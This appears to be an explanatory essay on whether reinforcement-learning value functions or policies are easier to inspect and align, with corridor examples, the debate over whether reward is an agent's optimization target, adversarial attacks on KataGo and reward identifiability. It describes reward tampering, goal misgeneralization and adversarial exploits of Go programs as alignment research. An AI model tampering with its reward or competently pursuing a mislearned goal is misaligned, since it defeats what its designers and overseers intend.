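# Are learned value functions easier or harder to inspect and align than learned policies?

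## Policies, value functions and models: what a trained agent contains

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. Researchers have built agents that play Go and Atari games, control robot hands and trade financial assets. The designer specifies the reward instead of writing the agent's behavior in advance. Training then adjusts a table of numbers or, far more often, the weights of a neural network, and those numbers produce the behavior.

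Some trained agents store a *value function*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Others store a *policy*, a rule for acting. Others store a model of the environment and plan with it, and many agents combine all three. The choice might matter a good deal to someone who has to find out what an agent is pursuing and perhaps correct it. A value function rates how good each situation is, which sounds close to a statement of goals, while a policy looks like a list of reactions.

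Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) point out in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* that practitioners in high-stakes settings often accept worse performance in order to deploy a simpler algorithm that they can understand.

### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some *state* $s$, the agent takes an *action* $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a *reward* $r$. The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ is the rule or program that does the scoring. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the history before them. (Real agents often get only a partial view of the state, such as a camera image of one stretch of a maze.)

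What the agent learns to maximize is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner.

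A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$, or *actor*, maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities of actions. A *value function*, or *critic*, estimates the expected return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. Q has the advantage of allowing a direct comparison of actions, as Greydanus and Olah (2019) point out in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*. V ranks only states, so an agent that has only V also needs a way to predict where each action leads before it can use V to choose one.

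The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the *advantage* of an action, or how much better or worse it is than the policy's usual behavior in that state. It shows which decisions matter. In Dispoto and colleagues' motivating example of trading, buying or not buying usually makes little difference to profit, but at certain moments it makes a very large difference.

For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the *Bellman optimality equation*:

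$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In this equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states. The optimal value of a state is its largest Q-value, $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$. The equation replaces an endless sum of rewards with a relation between neighboring states, and the optimal value function is its only solution. Most of the learning rules below use this equation.

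### A corridor with a coin

An agent can step left or right in a corridor of five cells. If it steps left in cell 1, it hits the wall and stays there. Entering cell 5 earns a coin worth 10 and ends the episode. Every other step earns nothing, and the discount is 0.9.

Working backwards from the coin gives the values. "Right" in cell 4 earns 10 immediately. "Right" in cell 3 earns no immediate reward but leads to cell 4, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and so on down the corridor.

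| Cell | Q for "right" | Q for "left" | V | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 7.29 | right |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.56 | 8.1 | right |
| 3 | 9 | 7.29 | 9 | right |
| 4 | 10 | 8.1 | 10 | right |

The values for "left" are surprisingly high because they are calculated as if the agent takes one wrong step, then turns round and heads for the coin. Choosing "left" in cell 4 adds two steps to the route, but the agent still gets the coin.

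Changing the discount changes the Q-values here, as it does in a very similar line of cells that Murphy works through. With a discount of 0, the only nonzero entry in the table is "right" in cell 4. With a discount of 1, all eight Q-values equal 10, including those for "left", because the agent can always get to the coin eventually and delay doesn't reduce the value. The coin's position and reward are the same in both cases. A Q-value combines how good the prize is, how far away it is and how much delay counts, so a reader who sees only the Q-value has to work out how much each contributes.

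### How each kind of agent learns

**Value-based agents** act by choosing the action with the highest learned Q-value. The standard example is Q-learning. After each step, the agent nudges one entry toward what the Bellman equation says it should be:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,y$$

Here $y$ is the target, $b$ runs over the actions open to the agent in the next state, and $\eta$ is a step size between 0 and 1. If the step size is 1, the corridor table starts at zero and the agent makes four walks right, each from cell 1, then the first walk sets "right" in cell 4 to 10 and changes nothing else. The second sets "right" in cell 3 to 9, the third sets it in cell 2 to 8.1, and the fourth sets it in cell 1 to 7.29, so the coin's effect on the table spreads back one cell per walk. In practice the agent also takes occasional random actions,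 since it can't correct the entry for an action it never tries.

When Q-learning stores its values in a table, they provably converge to the correct ones, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. With a neural network in place of the table, this guarantee no longer holds, and the estimates can grow without bound. They can also be systematically too high, because taking the maximum over noisy estimates favors those that overshoot. Greydanus and Olah illustrate this with a gambler who plays a hundred slot machines, hits the jackpot on one, and takes the value of the casino to be the value of that jackpot. A learned Q-function therefore may not match the values that the reward implies.

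**Policy-gradient agents** skip the values and adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the agent plays a whole episode and then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ so as to make the actions it took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_k \gamma^{k-1} G_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k|s_k)$$

Suppose the corridor policy has one parameter per cell, the log-odds of going right, and all four start at zero, so each direction has a probability of 50%. Suppose also that the agent walks straight to the coin in its first episode. The returns from cells 1 to 4 are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, and the factor $\gamma^{k-1}$ scales each of them to 7.29. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of "right" rises to about 59% in every cell. If the agent wanders before it reaches the coin, the update also reinforces some of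 its "left" steps, because the return is still positive, but on average "right" gains more.

After enough episodes, the agent contains only the policy "always go right". The coin's value of 10 and the 0.9 set the size of each update during training, but the agent doesn't store either number. A coin worth 20 would have led to the same policy.

Returns from single episodes are noisy, so most policy-gradient systems add a critic to steady them. In an *actor-critic* method the agent computes, after each step, how much better things went than the critic predicted:

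$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

It then moves the critic's estimate $V(s)$ in the direction of $\delta$, and makes the action it just took more likely if $\delta$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Late in training, the corridor critic's estimate for cell 3 is 9. A step right from there gives $\delta$ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, so neither the estimate nor the policy changes. A step left gives $\delta$ = 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71, so "left" becomes even less likely.

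**Model-based agents** predict the results of actions and choose by comparing predicted futures. From the current state, the agent uses its model to predict the next state and reward for each candidate action, then repeats this from each predicted state, down to some depth. Where the search stops before the end of the task, the agent adds an estimate of the value of the last predicted state, called the *leaf evaluation*. It adds up the discounted rewards and leaf value along each path, takes the first action of the path with the highest total, observes the resulting state, and plans again.

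A planner that searches two steps ahead from cell 1 of the corridor does not reach the coin. Its best path ends in cell 3, with no reward on the way and a leaf evaluation of 9, for a score of 0.81 × 9 = 7.29. Without the leaf evaluation, every two-step path would score zero. A planner that searches four steps ahead needs no leaf evaluation, because its model predicts the reward of 10 on entering cell 5, which gives the same score, 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. The coin can therefore affect a planner's score through the predicted reward or through the values at the leaves, and researchers dispute which of the two such an agent is optimizing.

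Deep search takes a lot of computation because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so large planners rely on learned shortcuts. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has one network with two outputs. The policy output ranks which moves to try first, which narrows the search tree. The value output scores the positions at the tree's leaves, so the search doesn't have to go as deep. Training shifts the policy output toward the moves favored by the search. AlphaZero is given the rules of its games, but its successor MuZero must also learn a model, which is trained to predict reward, value and good moves using the network's own internal representation.

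### What stays in use after training

In Q-learning, training produces a Q-table or Q-network, which the agent then uses to pick actions. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), value-based methods define the policy implicitly, through the value function, and there is no separate policy to inspect.

In most actor-critic systems, by contrast, only the actor runs after training, and it selects actions "without consulting a value function" (*Large Sequence Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, 2023). The corridor critic, with its informative values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, may therefore not be released with the agent, which would leave it unavailable for inspection. Some methods for training language models don't use a critic at all.

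Engineers need the critic only during training, so they can also give it information that the actor never gets. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives a language model's critic the reference answers to math problems, and cites game-playing systems whose critics had access to hidden parts of the game. Such a critic bases its estimates on information the actor lacks, so they are an unreliable guide to what the actor is responding to.

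Murphy notes that a single network often serves as both actor and critic, with separate outputs for the policy and the value. After training, the value output is unused, but the policy still relies on the layers the two outputs share, and those layers retain whatever they learned from predicting value.

A planner keeps its model and evaluator after training because it needs them to choose actions. But some systems use a model only to generate imaginary experience, on which they train an ordinary policy. This avoids planning at every step, and the deployed agent is then a policy, even though the method is called model-based. An agent trained without an explicit model may also learn one. Murphy cites a proof that an agent able to learn to reach any multi-step goal must implicitly be learning a model of its world. An algorithm's family determines which outputs the designers trained, but a large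 network may well contain more than those.

### Inspecting and aligning

*Inspecting* an agent means finding out what it pursues. *Aligning* it means making it pursue the right thing and keeping it so, including in surroundings that training didn't cover. It is tempting to assume that whatever is easy to inspect is easy to align, and the corridor already gives some reason for doubt. Its Q-table is pleasant to read, with numbers that climb steadily toward cell 5, but if the owner moves the coin to the left-hand end then the whole table needs recomputing. The policy needs only a "left" where each "right" was, although nothing in it ever referred to a coin. In the planner, the owner can move the reward prediction in one edit, and the leaf evaluations will go on favoring the old end until someone retrains them. (A neural network has no separate entries to edit, so all of this gets harder.)

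The simplest way an agent's goal can go wrong is that the designer writes the wrong reward. In Murphy's example, a soccer agent earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Two other failures can occur even when the reward function is exactly what the designer wanted.

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent that still avoids obstacles skillfully but navigates to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) adds the condition that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal.

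In the corridor, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned identical rewards throughout training. If the coin is moved to the left, an agent that learned to always go right moves competently away from it. An agent that moved aimlessly would be showing a failure of capability, and improving capability can make the effects of a bad goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a planner whose reward model has a systematic bias. If its predictions of the environment improve, it plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

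*Reward tampering*, or wireheading, means raising the observed reward by influencing the process that produces it instead of by doing the task. A corridor agent would be tampering if it made the scoring program record a 10 while it stood in cell 1.

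## Find which part of the agent decides its actions

Most trained actor-critic agents choose their actions with the actor alone, although the critic is more appealing to inspect. Setting all four of the corridor critic's values to zero, for example, would not change how the agent walks to the coin. It therefore makes sense to check that a part of an agent affects its actions before inspecting that part.

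### Reward shapes a policy without becoming its aim

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents generally do not have reward as their goal, even though training consists of raising reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

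Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The presses don't strengthen a tendency to seek presses, because no such tendency was active when the robot acted. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but it wouldn't want to press the button just because it knows this.

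Turner argues that selecting for agents that earn high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object around, training that selects for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it.

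The corridor policy from REINFORCE fits this account, since "always go right" contains neither the coin nor its value. The argument shows that training on reward doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't rule it out. Turner says reward-seeking could arise if an agent already acts on thoughts about reward, because training can reinforce those thoughts. Turner also admits that "thoughts" may be a poor way to describe what gradient updates do to a network.

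The argument is harder to apply to value-based methods. Turner considers value iteration, which repeatedly passes value back from each state to its neighbors. If a drug on the other side of the world carried an enormous reward, enough of these steps would send the agent to get it. Turner answers that guaranteeing this would require far more exploration than any real agent could survive. In a five-cell corridor, though, the agent can easily try everything, and the Q-table does track the coin. In September 2023, Turner added a note saying that the post addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO.

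*Two notions of a goal*, a later response to Turner, separates the success metric that guides learning from the target state the agent acts to bring about. If training stops at release, the agent keeps choosing actions but no longer learns from the metric. This leaves open what happens when an agent can use a reward function while it plans.

### The dispute over AlphaZero

AlphaZero can use the rules of Go to determine who has won when its search follows a line of play to the end. In comments on the forum LessWrong, the essayist Gwern Branwen has argued against Turner that this search makes reward the target. Given enough time, Gwern says, the search reaches the real ends of the game, and errors in the network's estimates no longer affect the result. On this view, the network is a cache that stores approximate search results to avoid repeating the work.

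Gwern also notes that Go and chess programs with this kind of search give up territory or pieces when ahead, to make the win safer, and take big risks when behind. The search passes back only wins and losses, so the margin of victory doesn't count. A program that valued territory for its own sake would play differently.

Turner replies that whether a system optimizes reward depends on which part of it mostly determines its actions. If that part were a search over actual rewards, Turner would agree that the system optimizes reward. But AlphaZero relies heavily on learned leaf evaluations, and a search that uses those may favor something that only correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces.

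Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that such a planner pursues its learned value function. AlphaZero scores most imagined futures with that function and uses the true result only when the game is about to end. Byrnes expects the difference to matter more outside games. Nobody could write a reward function that scores a vague idea for a new kind of microscope, but a learned value function could score it. The learned values also wouldn't necessarily approach the true reward with experience, because the world keeps changing, there are far too many actions to try, and the agent can't undo some of them.

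A small game shows how these positions differ. The agent moves, the opponent replies, the agent moves again, and the game ends with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The agent can open by capturing a piece or defending. If it captures, the opponent can either retreat, which leaves the agent one winning move and one losing move, or set a trap, which leaves the agent two losing moves. If the agent defends, it wins whatever either player does next.

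The evaluator learned from games in which captures usually led to wins. It scores the position after a capture at 0.9 and the position after a defense at 0.6. If the opponent replies to the capture, the score is 0.95 after the retreat and 0.8 after the trap. The two possible replies to the defense lead to scores of 0.6 and 0.7. The planner assumes that the opponent picks whichever reply is worst for the agent.

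| Search depth | Score for "capture" | Score for "defend" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 0.9 | 0.6 | capture |
| 2 moves | 0.8 | 0.6 | capture |
| 3 moves (end of game) | 0 | 1 | defend |

The second step of search doesn't help, because the evaluator also overrates the position after the trap. The third step replaces the evaluator's estimates with the real results.

Lowering the evaluator's 0.9 to 0.5 makes the one-move planner defend but has no effect on the three-move planner, which never uses the evaluator. If the reward is reversed instead, so that the agent earns 1 for losing, the three-move planner switches to "capture" at once, because it can always find a way to lose after a capture but never after a defense. The one-move planner keeps capturing until someone retrains its evaluator.

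So Gwern's description fits the three-move planner and Byrnes's fits the one-move planner, even though both planners use the same evaluator and reward function. Turner's suspicion about captured pieces also holds for the one-move planner, which takes the piece and loses. Calling the network a cache is fair if the search eventually checks the entries that matter, so the disagreement is partly about how much search that takes.

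### How search can miss an error

AlphaZero doesn't search every line to a fixed depth. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree one position at a time. Each *visit* follows promising moves down to a new position, gets a value for it from the network, and averages that value into the estimates along the path. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, give the usual score for trying move $a$ from position $x$:

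$$\bar{Q}(x,a) + C\,\pi(a|x)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)}}{1+N(x,a)}$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is the move's average value so far, $\pi$ is the move's probability from the policy output, $N(x)$ is the number of visits to the position, and $N(x,a)$ is the number of visits to the move. The constant $C$ sets the weight given to exploration. On each visit, the search follows the move with the highest score, and the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

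A low policy probability can therefore keep the search from trying a good move for a long time. Suppose $C$ is 1, the favored move has an average value of 0.9 and nearly all the probability, and the search provisionally values an untried move at 0.8. If the policy output gives the untried move a probability of 0.001, the search first tries it after about 12,000 visits. At 0.0001, it takes about a million visits. Even after the search tries the move, the value output for the resulting position may be wrong.

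Tamassia and Böhmer studied this problem by training AlphaZero agents to get past two walls with gaps in 8-by-8 mazes, then moving the gaps. With an unlimited planning budget, the search would eventually correct the network's outdated estimates. With a small budget, an agent can waste its visits on bumping into a gap that has closed. There is no penalty for bumping, so only the discount lowers the estimate, and at a discount of 0.99, ten bumps in a row lower it by only about 10%.

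The remedy changes the search and leaves the network alone. It sets $C$ to zero, which makes the search follow its current best estimate deeper into the maze. It also keeps part of the tree between moves and blocks paths that return to a position already on the path. Each change helped only modestly on its own, but together they made the agent navigate almost optimally on a low planning budget. An inspector who read only the policy and value outputs would have missed that the search made the difference.

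### What the attacks on KataGo show

Go programs are much harder cases. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trains in much the same way as AlphaZero, and its value output predicts who will win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers to beat KataGo. These attackers lose to human amateurs, so they do not win by playing Go well.

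One attack gets KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game while the attacker is ahead. A much stronger attack gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that loops round and connects to itself, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically predicts victory with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human at KataGo's normal level would easily find the moves to save the group.

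KataGo's developers responded by adding looped positions to its training. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved networks. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of that work by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, also gives a result for one of these attackers at a higher search budget. The table includes a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker take two stones.

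| Attack | KataGo network | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pass | 2022 | no search | 99.9% |
| Early pass | 2022 | 16 | 8% |
| Loop | 2022 | no search | 100% |
| Loop | 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Loop | 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| Loop | 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Gift | December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| New loop | December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| New loop | December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
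| Larger loop | May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But attackers trained against more search set deeper traps. In a sample of games against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid defeat. At 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

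In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained how the attacks differ. The gift attack exploits a blind spot in both the policy and value outputs, but it is only two or three moves deep, so search overcomes it fairly easily. Looped groups are rare when KataGo plays itself and come in an enormous number of variants, and training on some of them hasn't enabled the network to evaluate the rest correctly.

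Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. They replaced its convolutional layers, which process the board in local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A loop attack still won 78% of games against the new program at 65,536 visits. The weakness has persisted since. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke Jie, a top professional who had lost to AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb" and making messy moves that the programs passively follow.

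Exact search is feasible when the question is narrow enough. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes programs that determine whether a group of stones can survive. As they search, the programs identify the part of the board that matters and ignore the rest. The study analyzes 83 problems that they solved on full-size boards. Playing a whole game is a much bigger problem, so KataGo has to rely on its network.

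Gwern considers the KataGo attacks irrelevant to the dispute, because agents that don't plan tend to be even more vulnerable. The comparison holds here, since KataGo without search lost every game to the loop attack. But the claim that search overcomes value errors also has to hold at a practical number of visits, and in these positions it doesn't.

The attackers looked for positions that KataGo misjudges, so their win rates do not measure how often its value estimates mislead it in ordinary games. A wrong forecast of who will win is also a failure of capability, not evidence that KataGo prefers something else to winning. Still, an inspector who wants to know what KataGo will do with a looped group would learn more from its policy and value outputs than from knowing that it is rewarded for winning.

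### Whether the critic holds an agent's values

If a planner pursues whatever its value function rates highly, it makes sense to look for its goals in the value function, and perhaps to change them there. Seth Herd's *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) bases an alignment proposal on this idea. Herd suggests that human preferences may largely come from a critic in the brain, and that an AI with a similar critic would be easier to align than one whose goals are spread through a network.

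The evidence comes mostly from animals. If a red light comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine system learns to respond to the light instead of the food. If the light predicts food only half the time, the response to it is about half as strong. This closely resembles how a critic learns to predict reward. Brain scans of people who receive money or social approval are consistent with this, though much less precise. Herd extends the idea to abstract values such as freedom, but there is no direct evidence for that extension.

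In an AI built this way, the critic would score how strongly the system would pursue each imagined outcome. An engineer could prompt the system to think about human flourishing, then strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic. The system would then give higher ratings to plans that led to flourishing, and over time the critic would train matching habits. Herd acknowledges that someone would still have to decide what the system should value, find the right concepts inside it, and keep its values from drifting.

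A commenter on the post objected that heroin would strongly excite their reward system, yet they don't want it and avoid it. A lifetime of learning produced this avoidance, which the commenter argues is stored in the actor. Somebody who examined only the reward circuitry would conclude that the commenter values heroin.

This example combines the reward that heroin would produce with the critic's current estimate of how good taking it would be, which are separate in a reinforcement-learning agent. The critic learns its estimate, and in a person who has never taken heroin, the drug itself can't have raised it. The objection is therefore strongest against reading an agent's values from its reward function. It still has some force against reading them from the critic, because an avoidance habit can operate without any estimate of value.

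Herd concedes that habits may bypass the critic, at least until the action is over. When people do think ahead, Herd argues, the critic scores the consequences they imagine. If someone pictures withdrawal and a ruined life, the critic gives heroin a very low score. If those consequences don't come to mind, the decision may rest on the critic's prediction that heroin would feel wonderful. So the choice depends on the critic, on the world model that predicts consequences, and probably on the actor, which influences what the person thinks about.

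Herd's proposal needs an agent that uses its critic to evaluate imagined outcomes before acting. Most actor-critic agents do not do this, so editing the critic after training would not change their behavior. Inspecting the critic could also mislead, since Langosco and colleagues found an agent whose actor and critic had learned different goals.

### A test of run-time influence

For each component, the inspector can check whether the agent uses it when choosing an action, and whether changing it changes the action. Reading the program's code is usually enough for the first check. KataGo, for example, has extra outputs that predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point on the board. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo uses these outputs only to speed up training. Erasing them from the trained network would not change its moves, even though a map of predicted ownership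 would be easy to read.

Finding out whether changes to the value function change the agent's actions takes an experiment. The size of an edit matters less than whether it could alter a choice. For example, adding 5 to every entry in the corridor's Q-table doesn't affect the agent's actions, but raising only the value of "left" in cell 4 from 8.1 to 11 makes the agent turn around. If the actor and critic share layers, the inspector should edit the critic's final output, because editing the shared layers could also change the actor and make the critic look influential when it isn't.

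The experiment is more informative in positions where the policy output, the value output and a deep search disagree. In a position with one obviously good move, all three may agree, and editing any one of them may not change the agent's action. In the small game above, an inspector who tried only openings that the evaluator and the full search both favored would never learn which of them determined the agent's move.

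For a planner, the test has to use the same amount of search as the released system, because the results may well change with the search budget. A result for KataGo at 16 visits can't be assumed to hold at 10 million. The inspector can change the leaf evaluations, predicted rewards and policy probabilities one at a time, and record how often each edit changes the move. In a system like MuZero, the inspector also needs to test the learned model this way.

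If the agent keeps learning after release, the inspector also has to repeat the test after some further training, because a critic that doesn't affect the current action can still change later ones. Suppose the corridor critic's estimate for cell 1 were stuck at 20. The agent would still move right on its next step, but the update would use $\delta$ = 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 20 = −12.71, and "right" would become less likely from then on.

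## Work out what values and actions can reveal in principle

After finding the part of an agent that decides its actions, an inspector still has to work out what goal that part serves. Even an inspector with unlimited skill could not always do this, because agents with different goals can store the same numbers or take the same actions. Researchers call this the problem of *identifiability*. A reward function is identifiable from some evidence if no other reward function fits that evidence.

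### Recovering the reward from Q-values

The Bellman optimality equation builds Q-values out of rewards, so rearranging it gives the rewards back:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In cell 3 of the corridor, "right" has a Q-value of 9 and leads to cell 4, where the best Q-value is 10. The reward for that step is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. "Right" in cell 4 ends the episode, so there is no later value to subtract and the reward is 10. The reward for "left" is 0 in all four cells (in cell 4, for example, 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0). The inspector now has the whole reward function without watching the agent act.

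Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use this calculation to test whether a robot's goals match a person's. They count a robot as exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function. They assume that the robot acts optimally for its own reward function, which is a weighted sum of $k$ known features. The tester then needs at most $k(d+1)$ of the robot's values, where $d$ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. With three features and two possible outcomes per action, the tester needs at most nine values, however large the environment is. If the tester can only ask which action the robot would take, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that gives a good answer now might choose differently in the same state later.

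The corridor's Q-table still doesn't distinguish "get the coin" from "get to the right-hand end". To tell them apart, the inspector needs Q-values for states where the coin is somewhere else, and the table has no such entries. A Q-network would produce a number for those states, but training would not have corrected it.

### Many rewards fit the same walk

Suppose the inspector knows only the policy "always right", the layout of the corridor and the discount. The table below lists five reward functions for which that policy is optimal, with the Q-values each one gives in cell 3. The last column is for a *noisily optimal* agent, which makes more mistakes when the actions are close in value. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta A^*(s,a))$, where $A^*$ is the optimal advantage and $\beta$, set to 1 here, controls how reliable the agent is.

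| Reward function | Q for "right" | Q for "left" | Noisy agent goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for the coin | 9 | 7.29 | 85% |
| 20 for the coin | 18 | 14.58 | 97% |
| −1 for every step except the one into cell 5 | −1 | −2.71 | 85% |
| A fine for stepping left, rising from 0.73 in cell 1 to 1.9 in cell 4 | 0 | −1.71 | 85% |
| 0 for everything | 0 | 0 | 50% |

These are quite different goals. Under the third reward function, the agent's only goal is to end the episode, and under the fourth, it is to avoid stepping left, wherever the agent ends up. The all-zero reward is on the list because it makes every policy optimal. An observer can rule it out only by assuming that an agent with several equally good actions would sometimes take each of them.

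An inspector with the Q-values could tell all five apart. Watching the noisy agent is enough to distinguish a coin worth 20 from one worth 10, but the three 85% agents behave identically in every cell.

### Potential shaping

The reason is *potential shaping*. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state, with 0 for states that end the episode. Then change the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

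$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains each state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving. Over a whole route, these gains and losses cancel except for the loss of the starting state's potential, so the return of every route from that state changes by the same amount. $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ both fall by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages don't change.

If we start with the coin worth 10 and set the potential to 10 in cells 1 to 4, we get the third reward function in the table. Each ordinary step gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the step into cell 5 gives 10 − 10 = 0. If we instead set the potentials to the corridor's own values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, we get the reward function that penalizes stepping left. "Left" in cell 3 now gives 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71, and every "right" gives zero, so the coin no longer appears in the reward function.

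Designers use potential shaping to give an agent hints during training. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal. Cruder hints can change that. If the corridor's designer added a bonus of 3 for every step right, an agent in cell 4 would earn 13 by taking the coin but 14.2 by moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever. Potential shaping would also penalize the agent for each step back.

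Potential-based shaping is safe for designers because it doesn't change how an optimal or noisily optimal agent behaves, but this also means inspectors can't detect it from that agent's behavior.

### How much each kind of evidence fixes

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) derives which reward functions are consistent with each kind of evidence, assuming unlimited data and a known environment. Q-values leave the fewest possibilities. Noisily optimal policies leave more, because potential shaping can change the reward without changing the policy. Perfectly optimal policies leave the most.

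In the corridor, a full reward function has eight entries, one for each action in each of the four cells. Q-values fix all eight. A noisily optimal policy fixes the four gaps in value between "right" and "left" but leaves the four potentials free. A perfectly optimal policy fixes only that "right" beats "left" in each cell. We can construct a reward function that fits it by picking any value for each cell, setting the reward for "right" to achieve exactly that value, and setting the reward for "left" to anything that gives "left" a lower value.

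A flawed agent reveals more than a perfect one because the frequency of its mistakes shows how much each decision matters, but only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula. After one episode, the corridor's REINFORCE policy went right with a probability of about 59% in every cell. If that policy were noisily optimal with $\beta$ = 1, a wrong step would lose about 0.36 in every cell, but the true loss ranges from 0.73 to 1.9. The 59% mostly reflects how little the agent had trained. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real behavior rarely fits these formulas exactly.

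Even exact Q-values don't fully determine the reward function if the reward depends on where an action leads. Suppose cell 4 is icy, so that "right" gets the agent into cell 5 only half the time and otherwise leaves it where it is. A reward function that gives 10 only for getting through averages 5 per attempt. One that gives 10 only for slipping also averages 5, so the Q-values are identical. If the ice melts, the first gives 10 for every attempt and the second gives nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose outcomes have changed, a reward function that fits the old Q-values exactly can have any average reward. The same ambiguity applies to anything computed from Q-values, including policies.

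All the remaining candidates lead to optimal actions in the same environment, so somebody who wants the reward function only to compute an optimal policy there can use any of them. The choice matters when the environment changes. If a fault swaps the corridor's controls, so that choosing "left" moves the agent right, an agent rewarded for getting the coin should start choosing "left", while an agent penalized for choosing "left" should keep choosing "right" and end up against the wall.

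### Where the subtraction fails

The subtraction needs exact values, and learned values are approximate. For example, after the first Q-learning walk through the corridor, the value of "right" in cell 4 is 10 and every other entry is still zero. An inspector who applied the formula then would find a reward of 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9 for stepping from cell 3 to cell 4, and might conclude that the agent dislikes approaching the coin. Further training shrinks such errors, but the reward is often a small difference between large numbers. With a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, values are around 100, so a 1% error in a single Q-value is as large as the reward.

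The inspector also has to know the discount and where each action leads. Someone who assumed a discount of 0.8 in the corridor would correctly infer a reward of 10 for the coin, but would wrongly infer rewards of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the steps toward it.

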